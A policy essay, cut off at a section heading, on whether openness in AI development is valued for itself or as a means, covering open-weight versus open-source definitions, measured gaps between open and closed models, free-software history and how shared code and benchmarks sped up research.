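# Openness in AI Development: A Policy Goal in Itself or a Means to Progress

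## What can be open in an AI system

Openness in AI development means sharing research, code, data, or trained models with anyone who wants them. It comes in degrees. Some developers publish almost everything that went into a model. Others publish the finished model but not how they made it, and many let the public use a model only through a website or a paid API. People have disagreed for years about how much openness is wise, and the dispute intensified in 2025 and 2026, when freely downloadable models, most of them Chinese, came within months of the best American ones in capability.

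### What each part lets an outsider do

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network predicts the text well. The final weights are stored in a file that can run to several hundred gigabytes, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

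Anyone with that file and strong enough hardware can run the model without asking anyone. They can also fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a law firm's old contracts, to make the model better at one job or change its manner. This costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. One common shortcut, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers alongside them. AI Central estimates that this takes hours on a single high-end chip. The same technique can remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, and a developer cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

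The other parts give outsiders less power over the model but more understanding of it. A rival laboratory can learn from a research paper how a developer got a result, and can try the method itself if it has the money and the chips. Training code shows the many small decisions that papers leave out. Training data lets outsiders check whether the text is skewed, includes copyrighted books, or contains the answers to a well-known test. An outsider with the code, the data and enough computing power can change one thing, retrain the model, and see what difference it makes.

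A closed model gives outsiders none of this. It stays on machines that its developer or a licensed host controls. Users send it text and get text back through a chat window or an API, a connection that lets other software make the requests. The developer can watch for misuse, bar a user, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. When Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, retired two of them from its API in 2026, every application that relied on them had to switch or stop working, according to AI Central.

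### Open weights and open source

People often say "open source" of any model they can download. Strictly, a model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not its data and training code are public. Open source AI asks for more, and the usual reference point is the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024). The Initiative, or OSI, is the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source software. It adapted four freedoms that the free software movement had long claimed for computer programs. Anyone must be free to:

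- use the system for any purpose, without permission
- study how it works and look at its components
- modify it for any purpose
- share it, changed or unchanged

Training data was the hard part of defining open source AI, because developers often have no right to republish what they trained on. As a compromise, the Open Source Initiative requires developers to publish the training code, the weights and all the training data they can legally share. They must describe the rest of the data in enough detail that a "skilled person can recreate a substantially equivalent system" with the same or similar data, as quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*.

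The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not treat training data as the equivalent of source code, because people who modify a trained model usually work on the weights and do not go back to the data. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ongoing dispute in which one camp holds that data serves as source code, since the weights encode its statistical patterns, and the other points to privacy, licensing and consent. OSI's argument works well for the freedom to modify but is weaker for the freedom to study, because someone who cannot see the data cannot check it for bias or copyright problems. OSI itself acknowledges that training data is important for studying these systems.

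Most developers will not meet even the compromise. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that OSI's definition requires. (The ten-point definition that Mozilla prints beside this finding is OSI's older one for software, which does not mention training data.) Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence, but OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that this does not make them open source AI.

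Some models are fully open. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes its OLMo models with their data, training code and evaluation methods. A public consortium in Switzerland did much the same with Apertus, a national model it trained on public supercomputers. The table uses AI Central's descriptions to compare OLMo with GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

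| Part | OLMo | GLM-5 | What the part is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Published | Published | Running and fine-tuning the model |
| Training code | Published | Withheld | Repeating or altering the training |
| Training data | Published | Withheld | Checking sources, bias and copyright |

Many models are partly open. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 and described its training methods, but did not disclose the data. Smith and colleagues note that the Model Openness Framework, a grading scheme, put R1 in Class III, its lowest class. They also observe that fully open projects get less attention and use than large corporate models, so the word "open" in public debate nearly always refers to weights.

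### Who releases open models

According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025), the best-known open-weight models before R1 were Meta's Llama series. By late 2026 Chinese laboratories led. The main ones are Alibaba with its Qwen models, DeepSeek, Z.ai with GLM, and Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 prompted talk of a ban in Washington and an industry letter against one in July 2026. In September 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk concluded that almost all of the largest and strongest open-weight models came from China. A Japanese article on the analysis, @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, names two American exceptions, Nemotron from Nvidia and Inkling from the start-up Thinking Machines.

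Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten most used in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Seven of the eight were Chinese. The count leaves out everyone who buys directly from a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

American companies have moved both toward and away from open weights. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, withheld those of GPT-3, and returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss. Meta moved away from them, offering its Muse Spark model of April 2026 only as a service. Google releases a smaller open family, Gemma, alongside its closed Gemini models. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and it immediately ranked first among American open-weight models in Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*.

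Some licence terms are also getting tighter. According to @IT, Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model but releases a much smaller version under a permissive licence.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The open-closed gap is how long the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Most arguments about openness rely on it at some point. If the gap is short, anyone with the hardware soon gets the capabilities of the frontier (the most capable models at a given time), both helpful and harmful. Measurements from 2026 range from about three months to about ten, mostly because people measure the gap differently.

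Raschka's figure is the most recent. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap had been only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until the next strong open release, then drops, so measuring it on launch day favours the open model.

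To smooth this out, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, averaged the gap over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it compared the best open-weight model with the past scores of frontier models on its own index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The average gap was four months, compared with three in its earlier study of 2023 to 2025. But the method is lenient. Epoch AI recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results and treated an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model must instead have the higher score, the gap on the same data is six months.

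Mozilla used a different method to estimate a lag of 4.4 months, drawing on data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. By Mozilla's fit, that length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Still, Mozilla's estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

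Both figures describe models running on data-centre hardware. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists 64 or more specialised chips for serving it. According to Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of a leading index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. For a small firm that wants to run its own model, the practical gap is much wider than four months.

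Index points are an unreliable measure of the gap between open and closed models. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In November, Tom's Hardware put the gap at 18 points, 47 against 65, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Between the two reports, Anthropic released a stronger model, but Artificial Analysis also changed the tests.

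On cybersecurity the gap looks longer. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first public comparison of open and closed models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a software flaw, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, but the result fits a common complaint that open models do worse on long tasks. Either way, the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025.

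Three months later Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for the newer GLM-5.3, just above a closed model from March (157) and below two from April (162 and 165), though some of these scores come from only a few tests. The two April models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, brought one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Timing probably explains part of the difference from AISI's figure, because the closed models that AISI matched with GLM-5.2 all came out before those two. By October open models had still not quite caught up.

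Visual reasoning, like cybersecurity, has a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

The shorter estimates probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI itself says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their strongest models, which outside comparisons cannot include. Three or four months is therefore best treated as the low end of the range for general ability.

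The gap could also grow. In its November article, Tom's Hardware suggested it could reach nine months for Chinese models as the United States tightens access to chips and American laboratories make distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) harder. That is a projection from news reports, not a measurement.

These numbers don't show whether a small gap is good. Smith and colleagues brought researchers, officials and advocates together to plan for responsible openness, and found them divided over whether openness is valuable in itself or only for what it brings about. If it is only a means, the case for it depends on how much it speeds up research, lowers prices, improves security and increases national advantage, and on who gets those benefits.

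## Valuing openness for itself or for its results

People value an end for its own sake and a means only for what it brings about. Money is the usual example of a means, since almost nobody would want a banknote that no shop accepted.

Supporters of open AI seldom say whether they value openness for itself or for its results, and they don't have to while it seems to bring good results. The difference matters when openness leads to worse outcomes. If a closed model teaches children better, costs less and is harder to misuse, someone who values openness only as a means has no reason to prefer an open one. Someone who values openness as an end can still prefer the open model and accept the disadvantages.

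People sometimes give up things they value for their own sake when keeping them would do enough harm. A person who values honesty for itself may still lie to a murderer. Similarly, someone who would give up openness to avoid a disaster may still value it for itself. Whether they would accept slightly worse results for the sake of openness is better evidence, and the clearest test is whether they would still prefer openness if the results were exactly the same.

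The question already matters in practice because closed models are currently more capable than open ones, so anyone who cares only about capability has a reason to choose a closed model.

### Free software and open source

Programmers had this disagreement long before AI developers did. Shreeharsh Kelkar recounts in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history* that for the first four decades of computing, people shared source code (the program text that programmers write) mostly because it was convenient. Customers programmed their own machines, so manufacturers often gave them code to start from. Bell Labs licensed its Unix operating system to universities for $150 to $800.

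Companies later began to keep their code secret, and the free software movement started in response in 1983. Its founder, Richard Stallman, writes in *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* that "free" refers to liberty, not price, and that every user of a program should have the four freedoms that the Open Source Initiative later adapted for AI.

In 1998, part of the free software movement split off to campaign for "open source". Some of this group saw the new name as marketing, because executives were more receptive to claims about reliability than to ethical arguments. Others rejected the ethical claims outright. The two camps approve nearly all the same programs, but Stallman considers free software "an ethical imperative" and open source a theory about how to make programs work better. An earlier version of the essay, *Why 'Open Source' Misses the Point of Free Software*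 in Communications of the ACM, calls open source "a development methodology" and free software "a social movement".

Both versions contain a form of the test, in which a company writes a powerful, reliable closed program. The open source enthusiast is surprised that it works so well without open development, and asks for a copy. The free software activist turns the program down and supports work on a free replacement. In the earlier version, the activist has to do without the program in the meantime, which makes the sacrifice clearer.

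Stallman gives two more cases where free software and open source supporters disagree. In the first, film and record companies want software that restricts what people can do with the media they buy, and some open source supporters have proposed developing it openly so that it would work better. Stallman replies that if a program is meant to restrict its user, making it more reliable makes it worse. The second case is a device that runs free software but accepts only copies signed by the manufacturer. Anyone can read and edit the code, but owners cannot run their own edited version on the device.

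The essay also gives a practical reason not to rely on practical benefits when promoting free software. People who came to it for convenience will leave when a closed product is more convenient, and companies will keep offering such products, sometimes at no charge. Only users who value the freedom itself have a reason to refuse. This is a plausible account of what holds a movement together, but it doesn't show that the freedom is worth having.

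### When an open program is bad

The free software advocate Benjamin Mako Hill, in *When Free Software Isn't (Practically) Superior*, builds an argument on the fact that many open programs are not very good. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The Open Source Initiative's mission statement promised better quality, higher reliability, more flexibility and lower cost.
2. Many open programs, especially new ones, are less reliable and less convenient than their closed rivals.
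3. If quality is the reason for openness, each of these programs counts against it. Its supporters must explain the failure away or recommend the closed rival.
4. If freedom is the reason, the same program has delivered what openness was for on the day of its release. Its faults are work still to do.

Hill adds that most open projects lack the collaboration that is supposed to make them better, in which many people review and improve one another's code. Studies of SourceForge, a site that hosts such projects, found that the median project had one contributor and a project at the 95th percentile had only five. More than half were the work of a single developer with little outside help, including most of those with several releases and frequent downloads.

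The argument counts against the claim that open programs are better as a rule, but it is less damaging to open source as a whole. A supporter can say that most open projects come to little but a few very good ones justify the practice, and that counting projects gives a weekend experiment the same weight as Linux. Hill accepts that collaboration clearly helped many of the most successful projects. The figures do undermine the assumption that publishing code brings collaborators. They are also a reason to be careful with totals of open projects. For example, the Abundance Institute (2024), an American advocacy group, cited the 420 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to a US government agency as a sign of how widely people use open source.

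*Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025) notes that the most popular AI models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, often come from large companies that accept little outside help. Anyone who downloads such a model can change their own copy, but the company decides what goes into the next version.

### The free software movement on AI

Most public arguments for open AI resemble those of the open source side. For instance, the July 2026 industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, recommends open weights because they let many people find and fix a model's weaknesses. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, argues differently. Its clearest statement concerns "Responsible AI" licences, which let people download a model but forbid certain harmful uses, such as surveillance and crime prediction. In April 2026 the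 FSF called these licences unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses*. It objected that they restrict what users may do and still don't require developers to provide the full training data, training settings, trained model and source code, which users need to control their own computing.

The FSF seems to value openness for itself, since it rejects a restriction whose whole purpose is to prevent harm. But it also argues from results, predicting that more free software will lead people to build tools that pose fewer moral dangers. It offers no evidence for this prediction in the passage that Slashdot quotes.

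The FSF accepts that other moral concerns can outweigh freedom. A discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, quotes it as accepting that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold training data, such as patients' medical records. The FSF would still call the resulting system nonfree, but thinks that using it "could be ethically excusable". So it still counts the lack of freedom as a loss even when something else excuses it, which is how people usually treat something they value for itself.

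### The 2026 workshop

Smith and colleagues designed their workshop to have participants imagine good futures for open AI and work out how to get there, not to measure the division it revealed. They invited 88 people, added 12 whom others had nominated, and ended up with 75 registered participants. Based on the paper's percentages, 41 came from academia, 15 from non-profits, 11 from industry, 7 from government and 1 from a foundation.

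After a day of talks, participants spent the second day in mixed groups of seven to nine. They described the world they wanted in ten years, then listed actions that could lead to it, then the research it would need. The organisers avoided pushing for consensus because doing so tends to silence minority views. Afterwards the researchers searched the sticky notes and discussion records for proposals that could not easily coexist.

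The groups agreed on the future they wanted but diverged when they had to list actions. Some proposals treated openness as something to maximise for its own sake, and others as useful where it served equity or community benefit or took power from dominant companies. Smith and colleagues call this the tension between openness as an end and openness as a means. Their example of the first is a proposed "safe harbor for open developers", which would protect people from legal penalties for releasing a model. Their example of the second is a proposed liability regime that would hold developers responsible for foreseeable harms.

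Proposing a safe harbour or liability doesn't reliably show whether someone values openness for itself or for its results. Someone who cares only about results might want a safe harbour because fear of lawsuits would stop useful releases. Someone who values openness for itself might still accept liability, just as people who value free speech for itself can accept libel law. To learn the reason behind either proposal, the researchers would have had to ask what the proposer would say if the results were bad.

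Another note from the workshop, "open = inclusive... open = unbiased", has the same problem. Inclusion and lack of bias are results, even though the note sounds like devotion to openness itself. A person who believes that openness always brings these results has never had to choose between them and openness.

One group's notes included both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". Smith and colleagues call this a contradiction and classify it under a separate tension, between mandatory and conditional openness. The two statements could also be consistent, because people can value openness in itself but think something else sometimes matters more, or they can want a strong rule with exceptions.

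The workshop is good evidence that both attitudes exist among people who work on openness, but it doesn't show how common each one is. Most participants lived in the United States, the organisers chose many of them through their own networks, and the researcher who led the analysis also helped run the event. The paper says that such methods don't support statistical generalisation.

### Properties, actions and effects

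People can also talk past each other because they use "openness" for different things. Paris, Moon and Guo collected 224,123 abstracts of academic articles about anything called open, picked out 98 concepts, from open markets to open surgery, and compared how scholars define them. Paris and colleagues found three approaches, which apply to AI like this:

| Openness defined by | Example in AI |
|---|---|
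| Properties of the thing | The developer has published the weights and documentation |
| Actions it permits | Anyone may use, study, modify and share the model |
| Desired effects | Users gain autonomy, or outsiders audit the model |

Most definitions of openness in AI, including the Open Source Initiative's, list permitted actions. Paris and colleagues recommend defining openness by actions, properties and effects together. Properties are easy to check, and naming the effects gives developers a reason to bring them about. For example, if the definition requires an actual audit, developers can't meet it just by allowing people to inspect the model.

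This is sensible advice for a funder or a regulator, but it causes a problem for the test. If autonomy is part of the definition of openness, then a model that leaves its users dependent isn't open, and by definition openness can never produce dependence. Anyone who wants to ask whether openness is worth having without its benefits has to define it by properties or actions, not by its effects.

The approaches can also lead to different judgements in practice. In *When Openness Fails*, Paris and Rismani (2025) point out that a licence may allow anyone to modify a model even though most people lack the computing power to do so. They imagine an organisation that publishes everything about a language model for a minority dialect, hoping to give the dialect's speakers more say over their technology. The speakers may not know that they can download and change the model, or may have nobody to maintain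 it. The community would then still depend on the organisation, even though the release had all the right properties and permitted all the right actions.

### The case for openness as an end

The best argument for valuing openness in itself begins with who controls the software. According to the GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, when users don't control a program, the program controls them, and the developer controls the program. The essay calls such a program "an instrument of unjust power".

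People can object to depending on a closed model even if its developer does nothing wrong. The company that hosts the model can change it, raise the price or withdraw it, however well it treats its customers. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this kind of dependence domination. Their standard example is a slave who has a kind master but is still not free. By analogy, better service from a closed supplier makes the dependence more comfortable but doesn't end it.

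Some users value open models for reasons other than performance. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) examines 134 posts and 2,270 comments, drawn from a much larger collection, on r/LocalLLaMA, a large online forum for people who run models on their own machines. Members gave autonomy, privacy and the instability of commercial platforms as reasons to use open models, although they knew that closed ones performed better in some respects and were easier to set up. The paper distinguishes "purists", who want strict standards for the term "open source", from "pragmatists", who welcome any release that lets them do something useful. Even the pragmatists wanted control over the model as well as good answers from it. Because these users had sought out open models, the study doesn't show what most users want.

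Freedom of inquiry is another reason to value openness. If researchers can use a model only through its developer's service, the developer can refuse them an account, ban certain experiments or replace the model halfway through a study. Researchers who have the model's weights can investigate questions that the developer doesn't want investigated.

Science has long had a norm that supports openness. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1942) described four rules that scientists expect one another to follow. One, which he called "communism" in a non-political sense, makes findings common property. Discoverers get recognition, and sometimes a law named after them, but no right to decide who may use their findings. Secrecy violates this norm. The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish kept important discoveries to himself, and Merton quotes the novelist Aldous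 Huxley's feeling that "such a man is selfish and anti-social".

Merton thought that scientists follow these rules partly because the rules work and partly because scientists believe the rules are "right and good". He also described how a means can become an end. Three centuries before he wrote, natural philosophers had to justify research by its usefulness and by the glory of God. After many successes, people came to value research without further justification. Programmers may have come to value openness in a similar way.

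Merton was describing what scientists believe, which doesn't prove them right, and they don't always act on it. Later sociologists described a "counter-norm" of secrecy alongside the norm of sharing. As Mallick summarises it in *Counter Norms*, scientists protect their newest findings so that they can be first to publish or patent. The norm of sharing also applies to findings more than to the equipment used to produce them, and physicists who publish their results have never had to give away their laboratories. It therefore fits some parts of AI better than others, since a new training method is a finding, while a file of weights is more like an instrument built using findings.

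### Whether openness only serves freedom

A critic can accept all of this and still deny that openness is an end, because the argument for it rests on other values, such as autonomy, inquiry and independence from suppliers. If those are what matter, openness is a means to them, and its supporters should drop it wherever something else would promote those values better. Kelkar takes this view of software, writing that sharing code is a means people have used for very different ends. He adds that the free software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers, since most users cannot do anything with source code.

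A tool can also add to people's freedom whether or not it is open. Denver Gingerich (2026), in *My Keynote at SeaGL and LLM-gen-AI-assisted Reverse Engineering*, reports that people have used language models to get into their own devices, which the makers had locked against modification. Gingerich, who works for a charity that campaigns for software freedom, counts this as a gain for "digital autonomy". Someone who used a closed model this way would gain more control over the device but would still have no control over the model.

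Defenders of openness can reply that openness is part of the freedom to run and change a model without anyone's permission, rather than a cause of it. Citizens may similarly value elections because they produce good governments, but voting is also part of governing oneself. A ruler who offered equally good government without elections would still deprive citizens of a say in governing themselves. A person who has a model's weights, the right to use them and the hardware to run them already has the freedom that openness is valued for.

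A closed supplier could promise never to withdraw a model or read its customers' data, but customers would still depend on the supplier to keep that promise. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) calls such assurances "parchment guarantees" and contrasts them with open models, which users can run without sending the developer anything.

This reply works for the freedom to run, study and modify a model, but not for inclusion, fairness or good science, which are separate from openness and may or may not result from it. Privacy is in between, because a developer could in principle run a closed model on sealed hardware that nobody can look into.

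Openness means sharing with anyone, but a user's independence requires only that the user has the weights. A company could sell someone a copy to run on their own machines, with the right to alter it, and keep it from everyone else. The buyer would escape most of the company's power, but the model would remain closed to the public. An argument for openness based on users' control must therefore include a claim about everybody. The GNU Project makes one when it campaigns for these freedoms "because everyone deserves them". Stallman adds that sharing copies is itself a form of social solidarity, which a private sale would rule out. These claims give people who accept them a reason to value openness in itself, which the desire for their own independence does not.

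### A presumption of openness

A third position is a presumption of openness, a standing rule to favour openness unless there are strong reasons against it in a given case. People can adopt this rule without deciding whether openness is valuable in itself or only for its results. Its supporters usually care about results but doubt that anyone can predict them well enough for each release.

The Abundance Institute told the US government to begin its analysis of open weights from this "default position", because the benefits of open software had so far exceeded its drawbacks. An AI Frontiers article states the rule more fully, arguing that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Under this rule, the evidence for the risk must reach a minimum level of confidence, and there are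 exceptions for technology designed for unlawful use. The article would also accept a duty to get outside testing before release. Supporters can defend the rule without relying on the article's claim that the best models gave wrongdoers only "negligible advantages", which dates from August 2025, before the April 2026 jump in AI hacking ability.

One reason to have a rule, instead of judging each case on its merits, is that the risks of a release are easier to picture than its benefits, many of which come from people the developer has never heard of. Another is that the people judging disagree about what matters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered what might happen if the US government left open AI unregulated. It found some effects beneficial, some risky and some ambiguous, and concluded that the overall assessment depends on one's priorities.

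A hypothetical example shows when a rule does better than case-by-case review. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which ninety would each do one unit of good and ten would each do *h* units of harm. A regulator who examines every model wrongly blocks one in five of the beneficial models and wrongly allows one in five of the harmful ones.

- If the government permits everything, the total is 90 − 10*h*.
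- If the regulator decides each case, it wrongly blocks 18 good models and wrongly permits 2 bad ones, so the total is 72 − 2*h*.

Permitting every release is better when a bad release does less than 2.25 times as much harm as a good one does good. Above that ratio, even a regulator who makes many mistakes is worth having. A presumption of openness falls between the two policies because it blocks only models with strong evidence against them.

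The case for a presumption of openness therefore depends on how bad the worst releases are, and a developer can't recall published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes the opposite burden of proof. Its tiered scheme would base a model's openness on risk assessment and "demonstrated safety rather than ideology or commercial pressure". Both sides accept that the effects are uncertain, but they disagree about whether it is worse to hold back a model that would have done good or to release one that does harm.

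### A ministry chooses a model

Suppose an education ministry can pay for only one tutoring model for its schools. One bidder would publish its model's weights, code and data, while the other would keep its model closed. Officials compare the bids on results, meaning how much pupils learn, what the model costs and how safe it is, and separately on user control, meaning how far schools can run, change and keep the model without depending on anyone.

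An open model normally gives a ministry more control than a closed one, but not always. The open model might be so large that only a foreign cloud company could host it, while the closed model might be small enough for the ministry to run and alter on its own servers under a permanent contract.

| What the open model offers, compared with the closed one | Openness as an end | Openness as a means | Presumption of openness |
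|---|---|---|---|
| Better results, more control | Open | Open | Open |
| Better results, less control | Open if the end is shared knowledge; a hard choice if it is user freedom | Open | Open |
| Worse results, more control | Open, unless the loss is severe | Closed | Open, unless there is strong evidence of a real loss |
| Worse results, less control | Closed if the end is user freedom; possibly open if it is shared knowledge | Closed | Closed if the evidence is strong |

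People who value openness as an end would disagree about the two rows with less control. Someone who follows Merton's norm still has a reason to prefer the open model, because the knowledge in it would belong to everyone, but the argument from dependence gives no reason to prefer it, because the open model leaves schools more dependent in those rows.

In the third row, which is the test itself, someone who values openness as a means chooses the closed model, provided that control is not counted as a result. If officials do count it, they have to weigh it against what pupils learn, and the answer depends on the weights.

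Suppose that in a small trial pupils gain nine points with the open model and ten with the closed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Funding the open model makes sense both to someone who values openness as an end and to someone who presumes in its favor because effects are hard to judge. If a much larger trial then confirms that the one-point loss is real, the first person may well still choose the open model, knowing exactly how much pupils lose. The second person no longer has the same reason to choose it, because the effect in this case is now clear.

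## How openness speeds up AI research

People who value openness as a means to progress usually begin with research. They say that AI improves faster when researchers publish work that others can run, because each group can then start from the best existing result without rebuilding it.

### Frictionless reproducibility

A Stanford statistician has given the fullest account of how this works. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits AI's rapid progress to three practices that machine-learning researchers adopted more completely than people in other fields:

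- Data sharing: anyone can download the data behind a result.
- Code sharing: anyone can run the whole experiment again, exactly as the original team ran it.
- Competitive challenges: teams compete on a public dataset, at a task with a numerical score, and a public leaderboard ranks them.

Scientists had wanted this kind of openness for decades. In 1990 the geophysicist Jon Claerbout set out to let anyone reproduce his group's results from a CD-ROM, and he recalls that some colleagues thought the group were braggarts or liars. Even when researchers shared their code, people trying to repeat an experiment tended to run into steps that nobody had written down. If the attempt failed, it was hard to tell whether the original result or the copy was wrong. Donoho thinks this is why experienced researchers distrusted almost everything from other laboratories.

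During the 2010s, repeating another team's experiment came to require almost no work. A researcher could fetch the code and data with a line or two of programming and have the experiment running within minutes of hearing about it. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility". A team posts a result with its code, data and score. Rivals rerun it, change something, keep the change if the score goes up, and post their own version for the next team to build on.

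Donoho argues that all three practices have to be present, and describes what goes wrong when one is missing.

| Missing practice | What researchers can't do | Donoho's example |
|---|---|---|
| Code sharing | Build on the winning method | Netflix's $1 million contest |
| Data sharing | Rerun the experiment | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Challenges | Agree on a task and on what counts as better | Exploring a dataset to see what is in it |

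A contest without shared code can also reward luck. When the top scores are close, the winner may have made a few random adjustments that happened to suit the test, and nobody else can check. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded some contests that let entrants keep their methods secret, so the losers did not necessarily learn how the winner had won.

The need for challenges is less obvious, and Donoho accepted it reluctantly. Two groups can share all their code and data and still ignore each other. A leaderboard gives them a reason to rerun each other's work, because it shows exactly how much better the other group did.

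Donoho's evidence is mostly examples and almost fifty years of personal experience, and other things changed in the same period. He estimates that the world has perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as it had when smartphones appeared. Companies also spent billions on deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. He suggests that other techniques would have improved about as much with the same money and research habits, which would mean the money was as necessary as the habits.

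One of Donoho's examples complicates his argument. Since 1994, biologists have run a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, which Donoho thinks followed all three practices rigorously. Progress was gradual for most of that time, then jumped when Google's DeepMind entered with new methods and enormous computing resources. Openness helped, because DeepMind had decades of shared protein data to learn from, but sharing alone hadn't produced the jump.

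### Training an image classifier

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, used to test how well models identify what is in a photograph. A common target is 93% "top-5 accuracy", meaning that the right label is among the model's five best guesses 93% of the time.

Recht (2025) recounts in *an open mindset* that Google reached that level in 2014. Google used an internal system that coordinated thousands of processors, and it didn't publish the full training details. A team at Berkeley then partly reproduced the result, reaching 88% in half a day on 128 graphics chips (GPUs), which few universities could afford. In 2015, Microsoft researchers in Beijing won the annual ImageNet competition with a design called ResNet, whose repeated layers made it easy for others to understand and rebuild.

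In late 2017 a Stanford group opened DAWNBench, a contest to see who could train a model to 93% accuracy fastest and who could do it most cheaply. The figures below come from Petrik's *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results* (2018), one team's own account, and the final leaderboard in Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench*.

| Date | Team | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Stanford's starting entry | 8 GPUs | 10 days 10 hours 42 minutes | $1,112.64 |
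| April 2018 | fast.ai | 8 newer GPUs | 2 hours 58 minutes | $72.50 |
| April 2018 | Google | Half a "pod" of its own AI chips | 30 minutes | Not given |
| September 2018 | fast.ai and a US defence unit | 128 GPUs | 18 minutes | About $40 |
| March 2020 | Alibaba | 16 cloud machines | 2 minutes 38 seconds | $14.42 |
| March 2020 | Alibaba | 1 cloud machine | Not given | $7.43 |

From the starting entry to the best results of March 2020, the time fell by a factor of about 5,700 and the cost by a factor of about 150. Time fell much further because teams can pay for more machines and finish sooner by splitting the work among them. Alibaba paid about twice as much to use sixteen machines as to use one.

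One idea from the contest illustrates the cycle of reuse. Researchers building image generators and sharpeners had published a technique of starting with small images and moving to larger ones. The teaching and research group fast.ai adapted it to classification. Early in training, when the model gets nearly everything wrong, small images let it process many examples quickly. It can learn fine detail from larger ones later. Using this technique, fast.ai trained ResNet in under three hours on a single rented machine, and published the code.

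Amazon's cloud division then cut the time to 47 minutes on several machines. It cited fast.ai's result, suggested that similar techniques would reduce the time further, and published its own code. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) describes how Jeremy Howard and two colleagues at fast.ai then combined networking tips from Amazon's code, a communication library from Nvidia, a way of varying the number of images per step from Google, and an adjustment from a paper by the Chinese company Tencent. They also had their own idea of testing the model on whole rectangular photographs instead of cropping them to squares, which alone reached the target 23% sooner. The result beat Google's time with the same number of processors, on machines that anyone could rent.

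### How much of the gain came from sharing

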